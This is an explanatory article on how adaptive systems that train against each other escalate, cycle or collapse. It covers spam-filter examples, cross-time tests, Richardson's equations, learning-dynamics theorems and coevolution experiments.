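# Escalation, cycling and collapse when adaptive AI systems train against each other

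## What happens when two learning systems adapt to each other

Mutual adaptation occurs when two or more systems each change in response to the other's latest behaviour. Biologists have studied it in predators and their prey, and computer scientists have studied it since about 1990 in programs that evolve against each other. It now also occurs between AI systems that belong to different companies or people. It can make both sides more capable, but it can also make them cycle through the same strategies or leave both worse than when they started. The obvious statistic, the share of contests each side wins, often doesn't show which of these has happened.

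In a hypothetical example, a spammer uses a text generator to write messages, and a spam filter tries to block them. In round one, the filter has learned to block mail about prizes and lotteries. The spammer sends trial messages to a few of their own accounts, sees which ones reach the inbox, and adjusts the generator until it writes fake parcel notices instead. In round two, the filter's owner retrains it on messages that users have reported, and it starts blocking parcel notices that link to newly registered websites. The generator switches to short personal notes that have no link and only ask for a reply. In round three, the filter detects the sending pattern behind those notes, and the generator varies its wording and spreads the mail over more accounts. At the end of every round, after both sides have adjusted, half of the spam gets through.

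The result has now been 50% three times in a row, and very different histories could explain it. Perhaps the latest filter still blocks prize and parcel messages and now catches personal notes too, while the generator can get past all of these defences, so both have become much better. Or perhaps the filter trains only on recent mail and has lost its defence against lottery messages because nobody has sent one for months. The spammer's best next move is then to send one, and the sequence can start again. Or users may have stopped reporting spam, so the filter is retraining on noise, while the spammer's trial accounts no longer resemble a real inbox. In that case both sides are getting worse at roughly the same speed.

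A win rate between current versions only measures the gap between them. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on programs that evolve against each other, argues that a graph of scores over time is uninformative, because the opponents change and scores from two different generations are therefore values of two different variables. A rising line could mean that one side is improving at the other's expense, or equally that both are declining and one is declining faster.

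### Names for the outcomes

Escalation means that both sides become more capable by a measure that does not depend on the current opponent. One such measure is performance on a reference panel, a fixed set of opponents or tasks that nobody trains on. Researchers who evolved backgammon players in the 1990s used a standard evaluation program called Pubeval this way. A panel works only as long as it can separate good players from better ones, as Cartlidge notes, and designing a suitable one may be as hard as the original problem.

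Runaway growth is a much stronger claim than escalation, but evidence of escalation is easily mistaken for evidence of it. In runaway growth, each side's gain provokes a gain at least as large from the other, so the escalation doesn't slow down. Suppose instead that each gain provokes a reply half its size. A first gain of 10 points then leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. Both sides are still escalating, but their gains shrink toward zero. Runaway growth also requires that the gains come from the opponent's pressure, and not from, say, faster computers that both sides bought.

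The drawbacks of escalation usually limit it. In an example Cartlidge takes from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, predators grow large enough to swallow their prey, while the prey grow too large to swallow. Each side stops growing when getting larger would do it more harm than good. Once the side that can bear the greater burden has won, the loser's extra size no longer helps it, so it shrinks again, and another bout of growth may follow. Someone who watched only the growth phase might well have predicted that both sides would become giants.

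The lasting pattern in that example is cycling, in which tactics come back in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors, without any permanent gain in capability. Sometimes the contest itself is circular, as it is among the three types of male side-blotched lizard. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates against the yellow ones. The biologists Sinervo and Lively found that the frequencies of the three types rose and fell over six years. Cycling can also come from forgetting, as with the filter that lost its defence against lotteries. If only results against current opponents count, a side gains nothing by keeping a defence against a tactic that has gone out of use. A longer memory helps with forgetting, but it can't change which tactic beats which.

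Collapse means that learning stops or reverses because the signal each side gets from the other has become useless or misleading. The best-studied cause is disengagement, in which one side wins every contest, so the results no longer show which variants are better. If a spam filter blocks every variant a spammer tries, the spammer can't tell which came closest to getting through, and the filter's owner has no missed spam to learn from.

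Ordinary selection can push two competing populations to a point where contests no longer separate better individuals from worse ones. In Cartlidge's account, when attackers win almost every contest, only the few that still lose sometimes reveal which defenders are better. Those attackers score worse than their rivals, so they leave fewer descendants, and the information is lost as they disappear. Both populations then drift, and harmful changes accumulate.

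How much detail each side sees about a result strongly affects whether the two disengage. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon first tried an evolutionary method that counted only wins and losses between two populations, and it led to severe disengagement. Comparing members of the same population by their numerical scores against a common opponent removed the problem, because some bad defeats are still worse than others. Similarly, a spammer who could read the filter's suspicion score for each message could still learn from a thousand blocked ones.

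In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle at a weak level of play that neither has a reason to leave. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess programs that take turns to play white. If every program throws its games as black, each population wins 50% of the time, as it might if every program played brilliantly. Another example pits coin-toss guessers against coin-toss generators. Ideally, the generators would produce random tosses and each guesser would choose heads and tails equally often. But a population in which half the guessers always call heads and the other half always call tails also averages 50%, even though an opponent that noticed a guesser's habit could beat it every time.

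### The cross-time test

Interpreting the 50% result requires a cross-time test, which pits each side's current version against the other side's past and later versions. Researchers who evolve simulated creatures and robots have used forms of this test since the 1990s, under names such as "master tournament". It requires saved copies, or at least saved behaviour, from each generation.

In the tables below, A1 to A3 are the spammer's generator after each of the three rounds, and D1 to D3 are the filter. Each entry is the percentage of spam that gets through, and all the numbers are invented. The diagonal, where versions from the same round meet, is 50% throughout. Here is escalation:

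| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| A2 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| A3 | 90 | 75 | 50 |

Later generators do better against the same filter, as each column shows from top to bottom, and later filters do better against the same generator, as each row shows from left to right. Each new generator triples the odds of getting through, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, and each new filter divides them by three, which accounts for all nine numbers. A single strength number for each version is therefore enough to predict every result. This is called transitive strength, the part of a system's ability that lets it beat all weaker opponents rather than only particular ones.

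Cycling looks like this:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| A2 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| A3 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

Only two cells differ from the escalation table, the top right and the bottom left. The newest generator gets 25% of its spam past the oldest filter, and the oldest generator gets 75% past the newest filter. No set of strength numbers can produce these results. A2 does better than A1 against D1, and A3 does better than A2 against D2, but A3 does much worse than A1 against D1. An analyst who tested each version only against the generation just before it would see 75% every time and report healthy progress. To detect the cycle, the analyst would have to test against generations at least as far back as the cycle is long.

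And collapse:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| A2 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| A3 | 10 | 25 | 50 |

This is the escalation table flipped across its diagonal. The oldest filter stops 90% of what the newest generator writes, and the newest filter lets through 90% of the oldest generator's spam. Each side would do better if it restored its first version. The diagonal stays at 50% only because the filter and the generator get worse at the same rate.

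Disengagement is easier to spot because the diagonal itself goes to 0 or 100. A mediocre stable state produces a flat table with every cell near 50, but so do two excellent players who have both stopped changing. The cross-time test can't distinguish these two cases, so the players have to be tested against an outside opponent.

Real tables are larger and messier. The number of matches grows with the square of the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon reduced it by a factor of a hundred by sampling roughly every tenth generation of a 500-generation run. They counted a break in the race in any cell where a newer version lost to an opponent that its ancestor could beat. Some breaks are brief, while others mean that a skill has been permanently lost.

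A clean escalation table is also limited evidence of progress, because all the opponents in it come from one shared history. Miconi and Channon discuss an earlier experiment by the roboticists Nolfi and Floreano, who trained some simulated predators and prey against an archive of past champions and others only against recent ones. The archive group was better at beating its own ancestors, but in some conditions it lost to the group trained without an archive. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a comparison of four training methods for simulated robots, therefore separates progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. Researchers usually estimate the last by testing against opponents that evolved in separate runs.

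### Where the idea comes from

People most often compare mutual adaptation to the Red Queen's country in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen brought the image into evolutionary theory in 1973 to explain a pattern in fossils. Solé (2022) explains in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that Van Valen found that, within a given group, a species' chance of extinction did not depend on how long it had already existed. If N₀ species exist at the start, the number left after time t is N₀e^(−λt), where λ is the constant extinction rate, and half are extinct after (ln 2)/λ. This was surprising because adaptation should make long-lasting lineages less likely to go extinct. Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis accounts for the pattern by proposing that each species' environment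 consists largely of other species, which are also adapting.

Other researchers soon disputed the constant extinction rate, and a rival account attributes extinction more to climate and geology, particularly over long periods. The hypothesis has also changed in meaning. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post on the 1973 paper, points out that the original was about extinction, whereas the modern version is about fitness staying constant in a changing environment. This matters here because a constant extinction rate is compatible with any of the three tables above, so it isn't evidence that the survivors were becoming more capable.

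The phrase "arms race" has a similar history. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs wrote only that adaptation and counter-adaptation may produce "an unstable runaway escalation", and they listed other possible outcomes. One side can drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from doing so. Both can settle at a local optimum together, as flowers and bees may have done. The race can also cycle for ever.

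Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the "life-dinner principle", that the side under stronger pressure tends to pull ahead. A rabbit runs for its life, while the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner. With spam, the spammer is plausibly under more pressure, because a spammer whose mail stops arriving has no income, while for a mail provider spam is one expense among many.

### One owner or two

Adaptive systems can train against each other in two quite different settings. In co-training, one organisation controls both systems. For example, a mail company might build a spam generator solely to train its filter. Co-training includes self-play, in which a system's opponent is itself, a past copy of itself or a partner trained alongside it. In the other setting, the two systems have different owners and nobody controls both. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues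 (2025) worry about feedback loops, cycles and chaotic behaviour among deployed agents that adapt to one another, though they acknowledge that research on such dynamics has mostly used small abstract games and simple learning systems.

The settings differ in at least these ways:

- Speed of updates. A laboratory sets the schedule for both sides and can freeze one while the other catches up. Separate owners update whenever it suits them, so a spammer may change tactics several times between two retrainings of the filter.
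- Visibility of the opponent. A laboratory can save every version of both sides and fill in the whole cross-time table. A mail provider can run its stored spam through old and new filters, which comes close, except that stored messages are frozen and the old generator might have rewritten them on meeting a new filter. The spammer is worse off, with access only to the filter now in service and usually only to a yes or no.
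- Cost. A lost contest in a laboratory costs some computing time. Outside, it costs somebody money, and part of the bill goes to people on neither side, such as users whose genuine mail ends up in the spam folder.
- Who can stop it. A laboratory can halt the run or go back to last week's versions. A single owner can halt only its own side, and then the other side wins. Stopping both takes an authority over both, which is why Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulation could require pauses, returns to earlier strategies, or limits on the size and frequency of learning updates.

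Experimenters can also shape the outcomes they report. In the robot experiments of *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, they let the prey's wheels turn at up to 10 radians per second and the predators' at up to 8.5, so that neither side would reach the maximum or minimum score. The setup was therefore designed to prevent disengagement from the start. That is sensible for studying learning methods, but the absence of disengagement in such a run is weak evidence about systems with separate owners, because a mail provider whose filter wins every time has no reason to slow it down.

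## What mathematical models predict

A mathematical model can show which assumptions are enough to produce runaway growth, cycling or collapse, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular spammer and filter. Most of the models below were developed to study other things, such as armies, board games or strings of bits. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

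### Runaway growth in Richardson's equations

The best-known model of escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who wanted to understand why nations arm against each other. If x and y are the two sides' stocks of weapons, Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the stocks grow. The constants k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock. Restraint, measured by a and b, is how much a side's own stock slows its further growth, while g and h are constant contributions to growth that remain even when the rival has nothing. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) place their own model of AI-assisted cyberattacks in this tradition. For the equations to apply to AI, x and y have to measure capability on a scale that doesn't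 depend on the current opponent.

Both sides settle down if ab > kl. If y rises by one unit and stays there, x rises by k/a before restraint balances the extra reaction. That rise in x then raises y by kl/(ab). The race settles if this second rise in y is less than one unit, as it did when each reply was half the size of the gain before it.

The model is stable, for example, when k = l = 0.5 and a, b, g and h all equal 1. If both sides start at zero, they stay equal and each follows dx/dt = 1 − 0.5x. Capability reaches 1.26 after two units of time and 1.99 after ten, and it never passes 2. Raising only the reactions, k and l, to 1.2 produces runaway growth. Each side then follows dx/dt = 1 + 0.2x, and capability reaches about 32 after ten units of time and 268 after twenty.

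Cases near the boundary are harder to tell apart than these two. With k = l = 0.99, capability after five units of time is 4.88, and with k = l = 1.01 it is 5.13, yet the first race eventually levels off at 100 and the second never levels off. So a short record of two sides escalating is very weak evidence about whether the escalation will stop.

The condition depends on the product of the two reaction strengths, so a weak reaction on one side can be enough to prevent runaway growth. With k = 2 and l = 0.4 (and the other constants still at 1), the race settles at x = 15 and y = 7, even though x reacts strongly. The side that reacts weakly ends up with less than half of its rival's capability, which may give it a reason to react more strongly.

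For AI systems, restraint could mean several things. The most literal is upkeep: a spam filter becomes less effective as spam changes, and a better filter takes more work to maintain. Limited compute doesn't matter until a side gets close to the limit. Diminishing returns probably matter most. If each side's reaction grows with the square root of the other's capability (1.2√y instead of 1.2y), the runaway case above settles at about 3.1. Runaway growth in Richardson's model therefore requires the reaction to stay proportional at every level of capability. But AI could also weaken restraint by making each countermove easier. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, because it takes a, b, k and l as given.

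The equations can't produce cycling when k and l are positive. Each side's capability is a single number, so the model can't represent tactics that beat one another in a circle.

### Cycling between learners that each do well

Cycling requires that the two sides have a choice of tactics. Suppose a spammer can send messages with links or without them, and the filter can concentrate on one kind or the other. The filter blocks the spam if it picks the right kind, and otherwise the spam gets through. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to split their efforts equally between the two kinds. Game theorists call this equilibrium "interior" because each side uses every available tactic some of the time.

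*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that two learners using a large family of standard learning rules don't settle at this equilibrium. Under these rules, each side keeps a running total of what each tactic would have earned so far and moves toward the tactic with the highest total, while a penalty term stops it from abandoning the others too abruptly. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, has a version in this family.

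These learners are good by the usual standard, because each one's average shortfall against the best single tactic in hindsight shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, whatever the opponent does. Yet if both sides use such rules in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The same is true if the two sides use different penalty terms, and in networks of players who compete in pairs. The learners can settle only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each side always plays one tactic.

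The proof follows a small cloud of possible starting points, each described by the differences between the tactics' running totals. As the learners adapt, the cloud stretches and bends, but its volume stays constant, so it can't shrink to a point. Another quantity, much like the energy of a pendulum without friction, stays constant along every path and keeps the cloud from drifting off to infinity. A cloud of constant volume that moves within a limited region must eventually overlap with places where it has already been.

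The time-averages do converge to the equilibrium. In the spam example, half of the spam gets through in the long run and half of the messages contain links, as they would at equilibrium. But the filter could be badly exposed to one of the two tactics at any given moment, so an analyst who looked only at annual averages might wrongly conclude that the contest had settled.

That result is for learners that adjust continuously. Real systems update in steps, and this can make things worse. The simplest example is f = xy, where one player adjusts x to make f smaller and the other adjusts y to make it larger. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. Squaring and adding them gives

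(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. So the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, wherever the players are. With η = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 139 steps. A full circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. Cutting η to 0.01 reduces this to about 3% per circuit, but no positive step size removes it.

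If the players take turns, with the second responding to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so they go round an ellipse without spiralling outward. The timing of updates can therefore determine whether the swings grow or repeat. Separate owners, such as a mail provider and a spammer, update their systems neither simultaneously nor strictly in turn.

In the game f = xy, each player controls a single number, but modern systems are neural networks. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras studied games in which each player adjusts a network's parameters but the payoff depends only on the networks' outputs. Continuous learning still cycled in many cases, and simultaneous discrete steps still led away from equilibrium. The players could also get stuck at points that don't solve the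 underlying game, because small changes to the parameters no longer changed the output. This looks like a mediocre stable state, but the shape of the network keeps the players there, rather than the opponent. Modified gradient methods do converge in simple games like xy, but Flokas and colleagues report that those guarantees don't carry over to more complex games.

### The spinning top

The link-or-no-link game has no skill to improve. Chess and StarCraft have stronger and weaker players, as well as tactics that beat each other in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles there. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone,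 and narrow again near perfect play. Cycles are most numerous at intermediate strength.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can contain enormous cycles among strategies of intermediate skill. Suppose each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then one can construct about 2ⁿ strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy opens with moves that encode its identity, identifies the opponent from the opponent's moves, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies in earnest, so the proof shows only that such cycles exist, and a learner may never enter them.

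In a simplified version of the top, a learner is guaranteed to progress if it stores enough strategies. The strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles stay within a layer. The learner stores a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats everything in the store. The new strategy can't come from a layer below the store's best member, because it would lose to that member. It can come from the same layer, but only until the store contains that whole layer, and after that it has to come from a higher one. A store at least as large as the current layer therefore guarantees progress once the learner is above the widest part of the top. Below that point, the guarantee requires a store as large as the widest layer.

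Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether training against a larger store of opponents prevents cycling. They used nine games, with roughly 1,000 programs per game, some of which tried to lose. They began with a store of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest program that could beat the store on average. With small stores, the process cycled in every game. Above a critical store size, it reached the strongest program in almost all of them. In the Disc game, an artificial contest built to be circular, no store was large enough to stop the cycling. In a game where strength alone decides the result, a store of one program was enough.

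The programs in that test came from search algorithms, so the way the researchers generated players might have produced the shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore used records of more than a billion games between people. They found the same shape, and cycles were most common at middle ratings, around 1300 to 1700. Most players also have ratings in this range, which Sanjaya and colleagues take as a sign that cycles make it hard to improve. But a crowded range may also contain more styles of play, which could explain the overlap.

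It is not known whether spam filtering resembles chess or the Disc game. If it resembles chess, a mail provider that keeps enough old spam, and requires each new filter to block all of it, should eventually get past the cycles. Opponent archives apply the same idea in training. If it resembles the Disc game, no amount of stored spam will end the cycles. Even in a game like chess, nobody can work out the size of the widest layer without searching the whole game, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge.

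### How populations lose what they have gained

The models described so far assume that a learner can copy a good strategy without errors. Evolutionary algorithms instead create each new generation by copying selected individuals with random changes, called mutations. These mutations produce new strategies but also damage good ones.

In *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2024), Lehre proved that too much mutation makes it practically impossible to find a solution. The algorithm evolves two populations of n-bit strings. To produce each new pair, it draws two existing pairs at random and keeps the first if neither of its members would do worse than its counterpart in the second. Otherwise it keeps the second. It then flips each bit with probability χ/n, which averages χ flips per string.

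The threshold is χ = ln 2, or about 0.69 flips per individual. Selection picks any one individual fewer than two times per generation on average, and each copy escapes mutation with a probability of about e^(−χ). An individual therefore leaves fewer than about 2e^(−χ) perfect copies on average, which is less than one above the threshold. With one flip per individual, the average is at most 0.74, so mutation destroys copies of even the best strategy faster than selection can replace them. Above the threshold, the algorithm almost certainly takes time exponential in n on any problem that doesn't have a huge number of solutions.

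A mutation rate below the threshold doesn't guarantee success. Lehre also proved that the algorithm gets close to the solution of one particular game efficiently, but only for mutation rates of about 0.012 flips or less. The proofs don't cover that game at rates between 0.012 and 0.69.

Finding a good strategy is only half of the problem, since the populations also have to keep it. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, asked when two populations that have found an equilibrium will hold on to it. The equilibrium has to be strict, meaning that either side would do worse by changing alone. Let γ be the share of all possible pairs, one member from each population, that are at the equilibrium. If a fraction a of the first population has the equilibrium strategy, then a fraction γ/a of the second must have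 it. Selection raises these fractions to at least α and β, which depend on the algorithm. Finally, let q be the probability that mutation leaves a pair unchanged. The populations keep a share of at least γ if

q > q₀(γ), where q₀(γ) is the largest value of γ / (αβ) for any a between γ and 1.

Selection has to add equilibrium pairs faster than mutation destroys them. After one round of both, their share is about qαβ, which must be larger than γ. If it is, the chance of losing the equilibrium shrinks exponentially with population size, even over a period that also grows exponentially with population size.

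Stronger selection allows more mutation, which means a lower q. Suppose half of all pairs are at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If the algorithm chooses each parent as the better of two candidates and tests each candidate against two opponents, the guarantee requires q to be above 0.67. With ten candidates and ten opponents, q need only be just above 0.50. That threshold is almost as low as any selection method can achieve, because no method can reliably keep a share γ of pairs at the equilibrium if q is below γ.

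For the algorithm that Lehre analysed, on games with a single strict equilibrium, the formula is q₀(γ) = (3√γ − 2γ)^(−2), where γ is the share of pairs at the equilibrium. Its lowest value is 0.79, at γ = 9/16. This corresponds to about 0.12 flips per individual, roughly a sixth of the error threshold. When a quarter or less of the pairs are at the equilibrium, the formula gives no guarantee at any mutation rate. This is a serious gap, because a newly discovered equilibrium starts out as a single pair.

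Benford and Lehre also ran their two algorithms on three games, with populations of 10,000. In every case, the boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell between the limits they had proved. But the runs allowed only 40 evaluations per population member, which is brief for testing a claim about very long periods. The researchers also had to use games whose equilibrium they already knew.

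The same formula shows why disengagement leads to collapse. When the populations disengage, selection no longer favours the better individuals, so α and β equal the fractions the populations already had. Their product is γ, and mutation reduces the share to qγ. Even if mutation leaves 99% of pairs intact, the share halves about every 69 generations.

Pass-or-fail results increase this danger, but progress is still possible. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, analysed a game in which a design passes a test if it has at least as many 1-bits as the test. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that treats the design and the test as a single object gets no useful signal, so it wanders at random and almost certainly needs exponential time. An algorithm that improves the design and the test in turn gets close to the best pair in polynomial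 time, if the mutation rate is low and each round produces many offspring. It succeeds because the design and the test stay closely matched, so some offspring pass and others fail. However, the proof assumes that both start with no 1-bits, and are therefore exactly matched, so it doesn't show that the algorithm could recover from a large gap.

### A 2026 model of attack and defence

The sixth chapter of Nagaraj and Lee's monograph returns to quantities that accumulate, as in Richardson's model, but it treats attack and defence differently. The attacker has a capability A. The defender has a stock of prevention P, which includes measures such as withdrawing a password or removing a dangerous tool from an AI agent. The equations are:

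dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξA

Attack capability, A, grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ. Prevention, P, slows that growth by leaving fewer targets worth attacking. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate π, while the attacker erodes it at a rate ξA by finding new openings. The danger of irreversible harm is proportional to Ae^(−θP), so it rises with capability and falls with prevention.

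The model has one balance point, where attack capability A = π/ξ and prevention P = (1/θ) ln(μ/δ), but it is an unstable saddle point. If a contest starts on one side of a dividing line through this point, prevention builds up and attack capability dies away. If it starts on the other side, the attacker uses up all the prevention in finite time and attack capability then grows without limit. With the monograph's illustrative values (μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3, ξ = 0.5), the balance point is at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. A contest that starts at A = 0.3 and P = 2 moves toward containment, while one that starts at A = 1 and P = 1 leads to unlimited growth in attack capability.

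In the second outcome, which Nagaraj and Lee call "runaway", the attacker overwhelms the defender rather than both sides growing out of control. The defender's effort π never responds to the attacker, and prevention falls to zero while the attacker grows. After that, the attacker grows at a constant rate of μ − δ whatever the defender does. The decay term δA increases as the attacker grows, like Richardson's restraint, but the growth term μA increases in the same proportion. Since the model assumes that μ is larger than δ, growth always exceeds decay once prevention is gone.

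The chapter also compares the cost of detecting attacks with the cost of completely removing a dangerous option from an AI agent. Detection has to keep up with the attacker's current level, so if attack capability grows at rate g and future costs are discounted at rate r, its total cost is proportional to 1/(r − g). In the chapter's example, with r = 0.1, detection costs 5 if attack capability isn't growing and 50 if g = 0.09, while removal costs 2 in either case. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the faster attackers improve, the more defenders should rely on this kind of structural prevention. They add that the two kinds of spending have different benefits, since detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm.

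The claim that detection can't reduce irreversible harm is an assumption of this model rather than a result. The formula for that harm omits detection because earlier chapters assume that a reviewer can't intercept an irreversible action in time. That assumption fails where a bank can hold a payment for an hour before releasing it. The advantage of prevention is also smaller if a defender can make an attack harder but can't rule it out. The cost of partial prevention then rises in step with the cost of detection as g approaches r, unless growing attack capability opens up no new targets (ξ = 0). The monograph is preliminary, and none of its numbers come from real deployments.

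### Where deployed systems break the assumptions

In almost all of these models, the rules of the contest never change. Real contests change when a company launches a product or a new generation of language models comes out. An old spam tactic that returns after such a change may work better or worse than it did before. Keeping an equilibrium is also only worthwhile while it remains an equilibrium. A filter that perfectly preserved its defence against last year's spam would satisfy Benford and Lehre's definition of stability, but it could still be useless if the contest had changed.

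Few real contests are strictly zero-sum either. A mail provider could stop all spam by blocking all mail, but it would lose its customers. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' result still holds if each side's payoffs are rescaled, but it doesn't cover outcomes like this, which are bad for both sides.

The learning rules also need more information than most real opponents have. Each side has to know what every tactic would have earned, including those it didn't use. Spammers, for example, learn only about the messages they send. The evolutionary algorithms can hold whatever contests they need, because both populations run on the same computer.

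Richardson's equations and the continuous learning models also leave out delays and sudden jumps, so they couldn't reproduce something like a market crash. A provider that replaces its filter overnight takes one very large step. In the game f = xy, each round of simultaneous steps of size 1 increases the distance from equilibrium by 41%. A recurrent system may take longer to return to its starting point than either product stays in service.

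The theorem's guarantees about keeping an equilibrium get stronger as populations grow, and the experiments used 10,000 individuals on each side. A mail provider may have only one filter in service, and for a population of one the theorem guarantees practically nothing.

Finally, both sides may build on the same AI models. When a better model comes out, the spammer's generator and the provider's filter can improve in the same month without either side reacting to the other. An analyst who fitted Richardson's equations to data on these improvements could find large values of the reaction coefficients k and l, and might predict runaway growth even though the new model caused both improvements.

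## Experiments with evolving programs, robots and microbes

Most experiments on mutual adaptation between programs use a competitive coevolutionary algorithm, a procedure that evolves two populations against each other. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, used one for rock-paper-scissors that is small enough to describe in full:

1. Create two separate populations of 20 random players. Each player is just three numbers that add up to 100: its percentage chances of playing rock, paper and scissors.
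2. Match every member of one population against every member of the other, for ten rounds each. A player's score is its total over these 200 rounds.
3. Choose parents within each population by repeatedly drawing five players at random and letting the highest scorer reproduce.
4. Copy the parents with occasional mutations. Each of the three numbers has a 10% chance of changing, by up to 30 in either direction, and the program then rescales them to add up to 100.
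5. Go back to step 2 with the new players, and stop after 256 generations.

The safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but the populations didn't settle on it. When one played more paper, the other did better by playing more scissors, and the first then did better by playing more rock. A full cycle took roughly 40 to 45 generations.

Much of the method's appeal was that nobody had to define good play in advance, because the score came entirely from the current opponents. Its first big success, around 1990, was Hillis's work on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. As Cartlidge recounts, ordinary evolution had given Hillis poor networks. When Hillis evolved networks against a population of test lists, the best was only one comparison longer than the best known. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, points out that comparing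 this result with ordinary evolution wasn't quite fair, because only the coevolving populations were placed on a grid and interacted with their neighbours. Sorting networks also have a fixed scale of quality, which most contests lack.

Step 2 takes the most computation. With 20 players on each side it takes 400 pairings per generation, and with 1,000 it takes a million. A popular shortcut is to score each individual only against the other side's latest champion, but then a variant that beats that champion scores well even if it would lose to everyone else.

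### Pursuit, evasion and an ambiguous plot

In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved neural networks that steered simulated pursuers and evaders. To find out whether later generations were better, they devised a test in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents from its own generation and every earlier one. They displayed the results as a grid of shaded cells, which they called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". They expected steady progress to appear as a smooth gradient and regular cycling as diagonal bands.

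Real plots seldom look like that. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature: eight showed a smooth gradient, four were nearly uniform, and ten were "tartan", a patchwork of irregular lines and rectangles. None of the 22 had regular bands. Some researchers had read tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

To check this reading, Cartlidge and Bullock ran rock-paper-scissors in three versions. The version described above produced diagonal bands, as Cliff and Miller had predicted. In the second, they replaced the three percentages with small machines that chose each move based on the opponent's last one, so a single mutation could change a player's behaviour completely or not at all. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot was tartan. In the third, they kept the machines but switched selection off, giving every player the same chance of reproducing whatever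 its score, and the plot was tartan again. So even in a well-understood game, the plot alone couldn't show whether populations were cycling or drifting randomly, as they do when learning has collapsed.

Tracking the players' moves did distinguish the irregular cycle from drift. In the irregular cycle, whenever population B's best player came to favour rock, population A's best player soon came to favour paper, though two of A's eight turns to paper happened without this prompt. Under drift, the state of one population didn't help to predict the other. A similar test for spam would check whether changes in the filter regularly follow changes in the spammer's tactics, which requires a record of the tactics as well as of who won. Each comparison rests on one representative run, though. Cartlidge and Bullock also didn't try to measure the difference between the two tartan plots, so a better statistic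 might still separate them.

Cartlidge and Bullock expect most cycles to be irregular, because the time it takes to discover a counter-tactic varies. At one point population A kept playing rock against paper for 14 generations before it found scissors. Cycles are more regular when neither side has to rediscover anything. They also repeated a simulation of three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, in which one strain poisons a second, the second outgrows a third, and the third resists the poison and outgrows the first. All three strains were always present somewhere on the grid, and the cycles were fairly regular. Spammers who keep their old templates may be similar, since their old tactics also remain available. When tactics have to be rediscovered, the length of one cycle is a poor guide to the length of the next, so an analyst can't know in advance how far back a cross-time test has to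 reach.

### The hall of fame and three kinds of progress

Rosin and Belew introduced the opponent archive in 1997 under the name "hall of fame". *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* uses a version that stores the best individual of every generation and scores each new variant against ten stored individuals drawn at random. A tactic that beat earlier generations therefore stays in the training data after opponents stop using it.

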